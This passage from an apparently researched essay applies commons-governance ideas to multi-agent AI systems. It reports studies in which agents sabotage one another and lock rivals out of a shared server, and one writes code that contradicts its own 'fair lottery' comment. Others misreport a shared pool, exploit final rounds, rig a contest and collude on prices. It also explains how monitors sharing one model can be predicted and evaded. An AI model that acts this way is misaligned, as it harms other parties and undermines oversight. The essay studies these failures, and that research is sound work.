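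Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling them to pass their concerns to the manager. A duty that eight coders share equally seems easy for each of them to neglect, while the lead had a clear duty and the power to act on it. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, and a lead responsible for ethics worked outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the model for which the researchers give the fullest results, having this lead was enough by itself to raise the teams' ethics scores above a single agent's.

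The evidence has limits. The model that read the transcripts was given the outcome of each run, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, missing checks consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models. The teams also shared no scarce resource, and no member stood to gain by cheating. Agents working for rival operators would have the same habit of keeping to their own tasks, and would also have a reason to skip checks that might disadvantage their own operator.

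### Monitors that share a model

A group can appoint several monitors so that one catches what another misses. If each monitor independently misses 20% of breaches, two together miss 4% and three miss less than 1%. But if the monitors are all copies of one model and overlook the same breaches, they still miss 20%, however many copies the group adds.

The problem is more serious when the monitors also share a model with the agents they watch. If an agent breaks a rule because it misread it, a monitor running on the same model is likely to misread it too. Agents can easily make the same mistake. In the server experiment described earlier, all 16 agents made the same wrong choice, although they were choosing a server rather than judging one another's behaviour.

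Srinivasan and colleagues provide a closer test, with six forms of review. The reviewer was a separate agent for each coder, another coder or the manager, and checked either the quality of the work or specifically its safety. None of the six reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. Unclear responsibility seems to have mattered more than shared blind spots, though those may have contributed. The safety lead ran on the same model as everyone else and often succeeded, so the model could find the harm when one agent had the job of looking for it. Because every team used a single model, we can't tell from this experiment whether a reviewer built on a different one would have caught more.

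Sharing a model could also make checks predictable. In the inspection game, a monitor that checks one withdrawal in five keeps members honest only if they can't tell which one it will check. A member that runs the same model and sees the same information might predict which one and cheat on the other four. Monitors that share a model could also all inspect the same withdrawal and leave the rest unchecked. Giving each monitor its own secret random number would help with both problems if the model used it, but some models in the server experiments did not. Checking every withdrawal would remove the need to be unpredictable, but it would still miss any breach the model can't recognise.

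## Can agents punish, expel and change their rules in time?

Catching rule-breakers does little good unless the group can then change their behaviour. In the villages Ostrom studied, a small fine was usually enough because the offender stayed and needed his neighbours' goodwill. A heavy penalty for a first offence might have driven out a farmer who had missed a work day through illness. But a small fine does little to deter someone who is about to leave, or who can return tomorrow under a new identity.

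### What an AI agent can lose

The weight of an expulsion depends on how long the offender would otherwise have stayed. In the harvest model, a member who takes 40 fish instead of ten gains 30 at once. Suppose the group always catches and expels such a member, who would otherwise have gone on taking ten a round, with a chance *s* each round of staying for another. The average loss is then:

loss from expulsion = 10 × s / (1 − s)

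If *s* is 95%, an expelled agent loses 190 fish, far more than the 30 it gained. At 75% the loss equals the gain, and at 50% it is only ten fish. An agent loses nothing by expulsion if its operator started it for only one night's work, or if it can return at once under a new name.

Whether a penalty reaches the agent's operator depends on what the group takes away.

| What the group takes | When the operator feels it |
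|---|---|
| Access to the resource | The operator still needs the resource and can't send another agent |
| A deposit | Whenever the operator paid it |
| Good standing | The record follows the operator, not just the agent's name |
| Tokens or other allowances | The operator had a use for them |

In the experiments below, agents lose only points, fish or goods in a game, and no operator loses anything. The experiments can therefore test only whether an agent changes its behaviour to avoid a loss it reads about in its prompt.

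Some agents hardly change their behavior when the risk they face changes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute up to four units a round to a shared pool for ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the agents could lose everything they had kept, with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to certainty. Human groups mostly reach the target when the risk is high. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only reduce what they kept. Several models correctly worked out which choice would leave them with more, but their contributions barely changed.

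Such agents may need little punishment, but a bigger fine may also have little effect on them. The operator's instructions also matter. When the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff counted, GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high.

Agents take account of each other's reputations. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Older models cooperated in 58.5% of rounds with a partner of good reputation and 33.4% with one of bad reputation. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 also relied heavily on reputation and on how the partner played. An agent with a bad reputation would therefore lose some cooperation from agents like these, as long as the reputation stayed with it.

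The end of a game is a weak point, because no penalty can follow the last round. de Melo and colleagues found that some of the newer models systematically exploited their partner in that round, while others kept cooperating. In the game run by Huynh and colleagues, a single agent that stopped paying in the last round often caused the failure of a group whose other members had each paid exactly their share.

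### Will agents pay to punish?

Punishing others usually uses up some of the punisher's own resources, so it invites second-order free-riding just as monitoring does. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with SanctSim, a simulation adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the group's members share it equally. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, but the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

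In one of the two groups, members also get 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three away from the recipient. In the table, an agent counts as free-riding in a round if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
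|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
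| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less than the others. Most of them often stayed out of the group with sanctions, though o3-mini at its medium setting always joined it. Two of the five, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, had only one run each.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. Rewards may be enough for agents that are willing to contribute anyway, but a greedy agent that earns no rewards still keeps what it took. Punishment can be wasteful, though, because each token spent on it leaves the group four tokens poorer. At its high setting, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

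SanctSim also left out much of what makes a small fine work in a village. The researchers scrambled the agents' names every round, so no agent could earn a bad reputation.

Later tests of punishment have had mixed results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar game played by small models whose weights anyone can download. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, agents contributed less in the last round when they could punish each other. The drops tended to be largest in the models that spent most on punishment, and contributions did not change in the two that never punished. But most of the models raised their contributions over the game without any punishment, so punishment could not have helped much. In a single run reported in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions fell from 46% to zero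 over five rounds without punishment. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although the agents punished only at the start. A village fine should work the same way, but one run can't show that this usually happens among agents.

Groups of agents may do better if they shut out cheats or make cheating impossible. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% once agents could cut their links to defectors. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, 18 agents traded goods under eight arrangements, including one with costly sanctions. The best was mediation, in which a neutral program carries out a trade for both sides, so neither can take the goods without delivering. The most effective attack they found cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but did not bring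 down the market.

### Voting on a norm

A group also has to agree on what to enforce. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents decide each round how hard to fish and whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They see how well some of the others are doing, and they vote on a norm for the group, written in plain words. They aren't told how their choices determine their payoffs, so they have to infer this from results. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapses or an agent starves.

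With three of their models, the researchers then removed the vote, agents' ability to see each other's results, or both. Groups with neither lasted about 16 rounds on average, those that could only see others' results lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. The vote barely helped GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 17 rounds with it, while groups of the other two models averaged 32. When fish grew back quickly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outlasted all the others, so reasoning does not always undermine cooperation as it seemed to in SanctSim.

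Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in a separate simulation, where the agents followed simple programmed rules. Cooperation in that simulation collapsed faster without punishment. They left punishment on in this experiment with language models, so it can't show whether punishment by those models helped.

### Laws written as code

The fullest test of whether agents can change their own rules is GovSim-SelfGovern, which Gregory Rehm of Meta built for *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. For up to 12 rounds, five agents fish in a shared lake that follows the harvest model. Each needs seven fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

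After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between the members and a shared treasury, or remove members. The software first tests each law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic rule, for instance by creating fish from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and decide by majority vote. A law that passes runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

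Rehm tested eight models from four companies, five times each, on three lakes. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, so a group that expelled a member could still succeed.

| Lake | What it can supply per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | Falls to 32.5, but averages 35 over the game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
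| Too little | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to have helped when there was plenty of fish, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The improvement has a p-value of .035, which rises to .211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

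On the poorest lake, only one in 40 runs with laws succeeded. The lake could feed four agents but not five. An equal split would have given each of the five 5.6 fish, too few to survive, and the game rejected any catch limit that would leave an agent with less than it needed. Unless the group had saved enough fish from the early rounds, when the lake was still full, it had to lose a member.

### The laws failed at the vote

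The agents wrote laws that would have removed members. The table covers the 2,171 valid laws they proposed across the three lakes and leaves out a few miscellaneous ones.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member's name on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

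Voting against removals was sensible on the ample lake, where everyone could stay. But the agents were just as unwilling to remove anyone on the poorest lake, where they passed two of the 118 proposals to remove a named member.

Ninety-one of those 118 laws would have removed at least two members at once, often including the author, although the lake could feed four. Agents facing removal voted for these laws 6% of the time, and agents who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. Just one passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote it, and it removed four of the five members, including its author. Three of those four voted for it, and the fifth member survived to the end. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program chose members by how long they had been in the game.

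Agents that wrote removal laws almost never named anyone in them, and learned whom a law would apply to only from the trial run. On the poorest lake, agents not using extended reasoning voted for their own law 66% of the time when it applied to others and 19% of the time when it applied to themselves.

### How the ballot changed the vote

Removals that would take effect later passed more often, perhaps because they also differed in other ways. To test this, Rehm had all eight models vote on different versions of one real law from the game, collecting 2,382 usable votes.

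| What the law would do | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Remove a named member now | 8.3% |
| Remove a member later, with a line saying who it would be | 32.6% |
| Remove a member later, with no name | 54.7% |

A law that raised the chosen member's catch limit instead of removing the member got around 60% of the votes, whether it took effect immediately or later. Voters therefore objected to the removal, but much less when it would happen later. Timing mattered even when the ballot didn't name the agent. In a follow-up, a proposal to remove one unnamed agent immediately got 15% of the votes.

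Most voters had noticed what the law did. Two-thirds of those who voted on an unnamed future removal mentioned the removal when giving their reasons, and 80% did when Rehm showed them the full code instead of a summary. Showing the full code lowered support for every version, but the future removal still got far more votes than the immediate one.

Self-protection explains part of the pattern. When a proposal for a future removal named the agent to be removed, support fell by 39 percentage points if that agent was the voter and by less than six if it was another agent. An agent that wanted to get rid of the others could exploit this by proposing a removal that takes effect only in a future crisis.

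A one-sentence note in the prompt could have an even larger effect. In another test, agents voted on removing one named member from a lake that could feed only four. Without a note, the named agent accepted its own removal 34% of the time. A note praising duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling agents to look after themselves cut it to 2.5%. An operator could add either note to its agent's prompt, so a group can't count on its members to accept removal.

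Procedure also affected agents' support for removing another member. Support fell by 28 points when a note said that removal required a proven violation and an earlier warning, but by only 10 points when the note said that the removed agent would not survive. The villages Ostrom studied used similar procedures against offenders, but these can't settle who should leave when nobody has broken a rule.

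### Reasoning, a treasury and a single ruler

Rehm then changed one thing at a time on the poorest lake.

| Version | Success | Laws passed per run | Removal laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 2.5% | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Treasury with 100 fish at the start | 27.5% | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |
| One agent decides alone | 15.0% | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |

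Extended reasoning made agents far more willing to pass laws of every kind, and all eleven successful groups removed members. They may have removed too many, since groups that reached the end had about two members left on average.

With the treasury, groups mostly didn't need to remove members, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five. The lake fell seven fish short each round, so the treasury's 100 fish could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. But the agents had to pass a law to hand the fish out, and 29 of the 40 groups failed. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups never proposed a law.

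When one agent decided alone, without a vote, every removal law took effect. Success still rose only to 15%, and the increase could be due to chance. Voting was therefore not the only obstacle. However, these rulers also passed fewer laws than ordinary groups did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.

### Acting early enough

Groups that passed laws early succeeded more often. Across the three versions with voting, about 30% of the groups that passed their first law in the first round succeeded, compared with one in six of those that passed it in the second or third round and none of the 30 that passed one later or not at all. Groups that removed members early also succeeded more often. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. These numbers are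 small, and groups that were already doing well may have found it easier to act early.

Human groups have also changed their rules too late, though often for other reasons. At Mawelle, most fishers wanted fewer nets but had no power to refuse new ones. Rehm's agents had that power, since any law they passed took effect automatically, but they would not use it. Maine did not stop issuing urchin licences until seven years after the buyers arrived.

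People can also often share a shortage in ways that were not possible in the poorest lake. The Japanese villagers who broke their woodcutting rules during the depression could each take a little wood without destroying the forest. Much of what AI agents share today is more like that forest than like Rehm's lake. When a token budget runs short, each researcher's agent can run fewer jobs, and nobody has to leave. For such resources, the agents' record on catch limits is more relevant than their record on removals, and they voted down almost two-thirds of the proposed limits too.

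## What happens when one party controls the rules?

When a group can't agree on rules, one party may end up making them for everyone. Capture occurs when one party controls the rules, or their enforcement, for its own benefit. It differs from cheating because a party that controls the rules may never need to break one. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) take a similar distinction from research on governments. A firm has influence if it gets officials to apply a law in its favour, and has captured the state if it shapes the law itself.

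There are four main routes to capture, and a shared token budget could be open to all of them.

| Route | Example on a shared token budget |
|---|---|
| Taking more under the rules | One agent goes last and may use everything that is left |
| Writing the rules | One agent drafts a priority list that favours its own kind of job |
| Controlling information | One agent tells the others how many tokens remain, and gives too low a figure |
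| Controlling enforcement | One agent decides whose access to suspend, and suspends its critics |

One route can open another. A party that decides whom to suspend, for example, can silence anyone who objects to a new rule.

### Forest committees in Nepal

In Nepal's community forests, a committee of users writes the rules on who gets which forest products. *Rules of benefit distribution* examined 31 of these user groups and 310 households in the district of Baglung, and found that wealthy and high-caste households dominated the rule-making. Poor and disadvantaged households received more forest products where they had more seats on the committee. The seats may not fully explain this, since a group that cares about its poorer members might give them both more seats and more forest products.

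The kind of product people receive matters as well as the amount. In *Resource Distribution and Benefit Sharing in Baghmara Buffer Zone Community Forest*, Paudel surveyed 71 households in Chitwan and found that elite groups got most of the forest's valuable timber, while marginalised groups mainly got low-value products. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a rule that lets every household buy timber at the same price benefits only those with money to build.

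A poor family with a small share may still be better off than under open access, where the forest might not survive. But the review of Ostrom's principles described earlier suggests that lopsided benefits can also threaten the arrangement.

### Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each largely governs itself. Each edition's editors choose administrators, who can block other users. "Bureaucrats" can appoint administrators, and "checkusers" can see technical data that helps show whether several accounts belong to one person. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group with far-right views controlled all three roles on the Croatian edition.

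The edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007. One of the administrators who took over was for a time almost the only active bureaucrat. Another set up private chat channels and got friends appointed as administrators and checkusers. A volunteer told Kharazian and colleagues that one of the checkusers later fabricated account data. The group used fake accounts to rig elections and blocked its critics. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration and extermination camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the edition's article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp".

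The Serbian edition avoided this, although it ran on the same software, had about as many readers and attracted nationalists of its own. One of its founders promoted anyone who edited for a month to administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months to bureaucrat. This brought in people with opposing politics, and no faction became dominant. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators, and allowed only accounts at least three months old to vote on them. The Croatian page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021.

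Kharazian and colleagues conclude that early openness and formal limits on administrators protected the Serbian edition. Extra administrators made it harder for any one clique to take control. Openness hurt the fishers of Mawelle, who lost their profits by letting in too many people, because the extra nets used up the beach's capacity. A group may therefore want to restrict who can draw on the resource while letting many people help run it.

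This explanation rests on 15 interviews and a comparison of two editions whose outcomes were already known. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, about 318 a month compared with 181 on the Croatian edition. The capture may have caused part of that gap, since several interviewees said the hostile atmosphere had driven Croatian editors away. But the Croatian case does not seem to be isolated, as editors have reported similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

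Outsiders helped to end the capture of Croatian Wikipedia. Croatian editors had complained in public for years, but the people they complained about controlled the local procedures. In November 2020, a discussion open to editors from every Wikipedia edition led to a ban on the leading administrator across all editions (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*).

On a server that AI agents share, someone has the power to add accounts, read the logs and suspend access. If one agent holds all three powers, the others may be unable to prove that it has misused them, because it also controls the evidence.

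### A majority borrowed for one transaction

The capture of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, took about a day. Token holders could vote on proposals to change the project, and software carried out the ones they approved, much as it did for the agents in Rehm's fishing game. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after it had been open for 24 hours.

In April 2022, someone submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets to themselves. After the 24 hours, this person took out a flash loan of more than a billion dollars. A flash loan needs no collateral because the whole transaction is cancelled if the borrower doesn't repay the loan within it. The attacker used the money to acquire a two-thirds majority, passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* notes that the majority existed for only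 one transaction and that the code followed its rules exactly. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker made about $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

Beanstalk's members could do little after the attack except ask for the money back. The project offered the attacker a reward for returning 90% of it (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). An outside firm had audited Beanstalk's code but later said the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed the firm's account (Blockworks, *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*).

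Beanstalk could have counted votes as of an earlier date, so that a loan taken out on the day of the vote would have given the borrower no influence. The Serbian Wikipedia's three-month rule similarly keeps newly created accounts from voting. Among AI agents, such a rule would stop an operator from gaining votes by starting ten copies just beforehand. But it would also exclude every honest agent that exists for only one night's work, so those agents' operators would have to hold the votes instead.

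### Bosses and kings: the experiment with people

These cases show that capture happens, but not how much damage the extra power does by itself. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, tested this with students in groups of four. Each group started with a common pool of $120, and each member could take up to $30 of it. Every $3 a member took was worth only $1 to that member, and the four shared whatever was left:

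earnings = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

Taking $3 therefore earns a member $1 but reduces everyone's share by 75 cents. The taker nets 25 cents, while the group as a whole loses $2. Each member earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everyone takes the maximum.

In some groups, all four members chose at the same time. In others, three chose first, and the fourth, called the boss, saw their choices before taking up to $30. In a third set of groups, the fourth member was a king, who could take everything that was left. Each group played only once.

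Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = .71). But the experiment had only eight groups with a boss and nine groups of equals, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Groups with a king did much worse. The three ordinary members took about $17 each on average, which left about $70, and the king then took about $48 of that. By the earnings formula, taking $48 rather than nothing gained the average king about $4 and cost each of the other three about $12.

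The other members also took more than people did in groups of equals, so some of the damage happened before the king made any choice. They had less reason to hold back because the king could take whatever they left.

Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran a version with the same possible earnings, in which members started with their own money and decided how much to put into the pool. Kings in that version took an average of only 63 cents of what the others had contributed. In the common-pool version, they took $18.16 beyond the $30 limit that applied to everyone else. People seem more willing to take money that others have left in a shared pool than money that others have contributed to it. A token budget that belongs to the whole group from the start is more like the common-pool version.

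### The same game with AI agents

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, turned this experiment into a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of one model play for up to 12 rounds with the same pool and the same earnings formula. The pool follows the harvest model with a capacity of $120, so the group can take $60 a round forever. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses. There are four games:

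- **Equals.** All four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** Three agents choose first. The boss sees what they took, then takes up to $30.
- **King.** The last agent can take everything that is left.
- **King who can misreport.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose. They can't see the true figure, and the king may give a false one.

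Borah ran each game five times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for the six models in the main tests.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
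| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average fall compared with equals | – | 53% | 77% | 87% |

Borah tested five more models, from other companies. Four of them always kept the pool going under a boss, which reduces the average fall across all eleven models to 35%. Under kings, the five did little better than the first six. Only Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in every run with an ordinary king, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in any run with a king who could misreport.

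The limit on the boss helped pools last much longer. Across the six main models, they lasted 8.2 rounds on average under a boss and 4.5 under a king. But a pool can survive while one agent takes far more than the others. GPT-5's bosses took about $30 a round, while each worker took about $9. The total of about $57 was just under the $60 that the pool can replace, so this arrangement would count as a complete success if survival were the only measure.

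Many of the kings also damaged their own interests. The four agents in GPT-4o-mini's groups with a king earned $42 in total before the pool collapsed, while each agent in its groups of equals earned about $258. These kings don't seem to have misunderstood the arithmetic, because GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every test question about sustainable amounts. Nor do they seem to have just been playing the part of a greedy king, because the results hardly changed when Borah replaced the titles with neutral names for two of the models.

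Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by giving too low a figure so that the others would take less. Their instructions stated that the figure need not be true, so this doesn't show that they would have lied unprompted. Misreporting gave the king a larger share, but any effect on how long the pool lasted was small enough to be due to chance.

The other agents could in principle have caught the lie by working out the new stock from the previous round. In a separate test of this skill, o4-mini spotted every false figure, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B missed almost all of them. But o4-mini's groups still collapsed in about one round, and its agents had no way to punish a king they caught lying. Anthropic found that newer Claude models were better at working out which of four sources was lying, but this would help a group only if it could act on that knowledge.

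GPT-4o's kings were much more restrained than human kings, taking $17.40 in the first round compared with about $48. Borah describes them as the closest to human kings, but bases this on a human figure of $18.16, which leaves out the first $30 that human kings took. GPT-4o's kings also had earnings in later rounds to protect, whereas the students who acted as human kings played only once. In the final round, when restraint could no longer benefit them, GPT-4o's kings took about $75.

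Five runs per game are too few for precise percentages. A model that fails four times in ten would still survive all five runs about 8% of the time. Still, chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's drop from five successes to none. Newer models have replaced most of those Borah tested, and they might behave differently. The agents also couldn't talk, punish the king or replace him, so the experiment shows what happens once an agent has unchecked power. It can't show whether agents would seek such power.

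### Three agents and one server

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to that question. Three copies of a Claude model shared a server, and each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the server. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, or the conflict continued until time ran out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce.

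In some Mythos 5 runs, the truce came after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. Anthropic also found that more capable models were not always better at cooperating and could take forceful action more quickly. When agents made peace, they often explained their conflicting instructions to each other and asked for a person to step in.

Some agents settled the dispute with a contest over which language's version of the program performed best. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their users' instructions. The Rust agent had shaped the rules to suit itself, as the wealthy households did in Baglung, but an observer who saw only that all three had agreed to the contest might have called it good self-government.

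### Who would capture an AI arrangement?

The agents that locked others out were trying to finish a task that someone had given them. An agent could also want control for reasons of its own, but this experiment gives no evidence of that. When an agent takes over a shared resource to carry out its instructions, its operator usually benefits, even if the operator never asked for a takeover.

An operator can also plan a takeover. It could enter enough copies of its agent to win every vote, or steer its agents' votes with a line in the prompt, as Rehm's notes did. Giving each operator one vote would prevent a takeover by copies, but operators could still make secret deals with each other.

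Giving each operator one vote does not stop a model's developer from influencing the result. Suppose twenty operators each enter one agent, and fourteen run on the same model. The model's developer has no vote, but an update that changes how the model judges proposals could change fourteen votes at once, more than the two-thirds that Beanstalk required. If the developer also sells a service the group is considering, it could gain from a small bias in favour of that service. The operators might not notice, since each would see only its own agent making a reasonable-looking choice.

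This last danger is hypothetical, and a developer could also produce the same votes unintentionally. The agents' behaviour would then be correlated, but it would be capture only if the developer controlled the rules for its own benefit. Members would struggle to tell correlation from capture by looking at the votes alone. Using several developers' models would reduce both risks, as long as no single model held a majority.

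### Leaders who help

One objection is that groups of AI agents often need a leader. Leaders helped the token-budget and coding teams described earlier, and a single ruler did no clear harm in Rehm's fishery. A group that gave no one authority, for fear of capture, might waste more than a greedy leader would take.

Leadership does not always help. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build a computer game, naming one of them chief executive made little difference. The successful token-budget lead had no jobs of its own, so it had nothing to gain by favouring anyone, whereas Borah's destructive kings competed with the agents they ruled. The experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't prove that this explains the different outcomes, but they suggest that a group should choose a leader with no share in the resource. If that is impossible, the group can limit the leader's share,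 as SovSim did with its bosses.

A limit on a leader works only while someone or something else can enforce it. SovSim's software prevented a boss from taking more than $30. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators controlled enforcement, and people from outside the edition had to remove them. An AI group that wants the benefits of a leader would need a similar way to remove one, but whoever held that power could also be captured.

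## What if the arrangement works for its members and harms everyone else?

A group can keep out strangers, watch its members, punish cheats and prevent a takeover, and still harm people outside it. Ostrom's design principles describe how a group keeps up cooperation, not whether its aim is good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, in which AI agents cooperate successfully at others' expense, as a separate kind of failure from miscoordination and conflict.

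### A cartel needs what a pasture needs

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree not to compete, usually on price. Its members all benefit from the high price, but any of them can spoil it by selling for less, so they need much the same rules as a village with a common pasture.

| What the group needs | On a pasture | In a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Outsiders can't graze their animals | New sellers can't undercut the price |
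| A rule that fits conditions | As many cows as a villager can feed over winter | A price that buyers will still pay |
| Monitoring | Counting the cows | Watching each other's prices |
| Sanctions | A fine | A price war that wipes out the cheat's profit |

The principle that officials should accept users' right to organise also helps a cartel, because a cartel lasts longer if nobody enforces competition law. Another principle gives the people affected by the rules a say in changing them, but in Ostrom's cases this meant the people who used the resource. A cartel could therefore follow the principle without giving buyers a say, even though its prices affect them.

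Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion as sellers earning more together than they would under competition, with none able to gain by breaking away because of how the others would respond. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item. In every round one buyer takes the cheapest offer, and sellers that tie share the profit. If all three charge 16, each earns 2 a round. A seller that drops to 15 wins the whole sale and earns 5. But if the others then sell at 10 for the rest of the game, that seller gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so undercutting is profitable only if at most one more round follows.

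If nobody knows when the game will end, a cartel of *n* sellers can hold together when

chance of another round ≥ 1 − 1/n

If a seller who cheats undercuts the others slightly, takes almost the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards, three sellers need a 67% chance of another round to sustain a cartel, and eight need 87.5%. Small groups of long-lasting members can therefore run a cartel more easily, just as they can run a fishery more easily. Giving AI agents lasting identities would make both easier.

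### Sellers that stopped competing

Anthropic tested whether agents would form a cartel without being told to. In each run, three to eight agents with identical costs sold the same product, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's profits and proposed dividing the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

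When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard, and copies of one model may choose the same price independently. The gap between the matched price and cost is a better indicator of collusion.

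Huang and colleagues ran a similar game with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. The sellers could message each other, and the prompts never mentioned collusion. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs when the prompt contained only the rules and the goal, in none of five when it also included advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it included both that advice and a patient, long-term personality for the sellers.

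With so few runs, chance could explain these differences. The test is also looser than the researchers' own definition, because it does not check whether the sellers would have punished a seller that undercut the others. But four collusive runs out of fifteen are enough to show that agents can drift into high prices unprompted. Huang and colleagues also found that telling agents to avoid collusion or behave fairly was often not enough without enforcement. They recommend oversight from outside the group.

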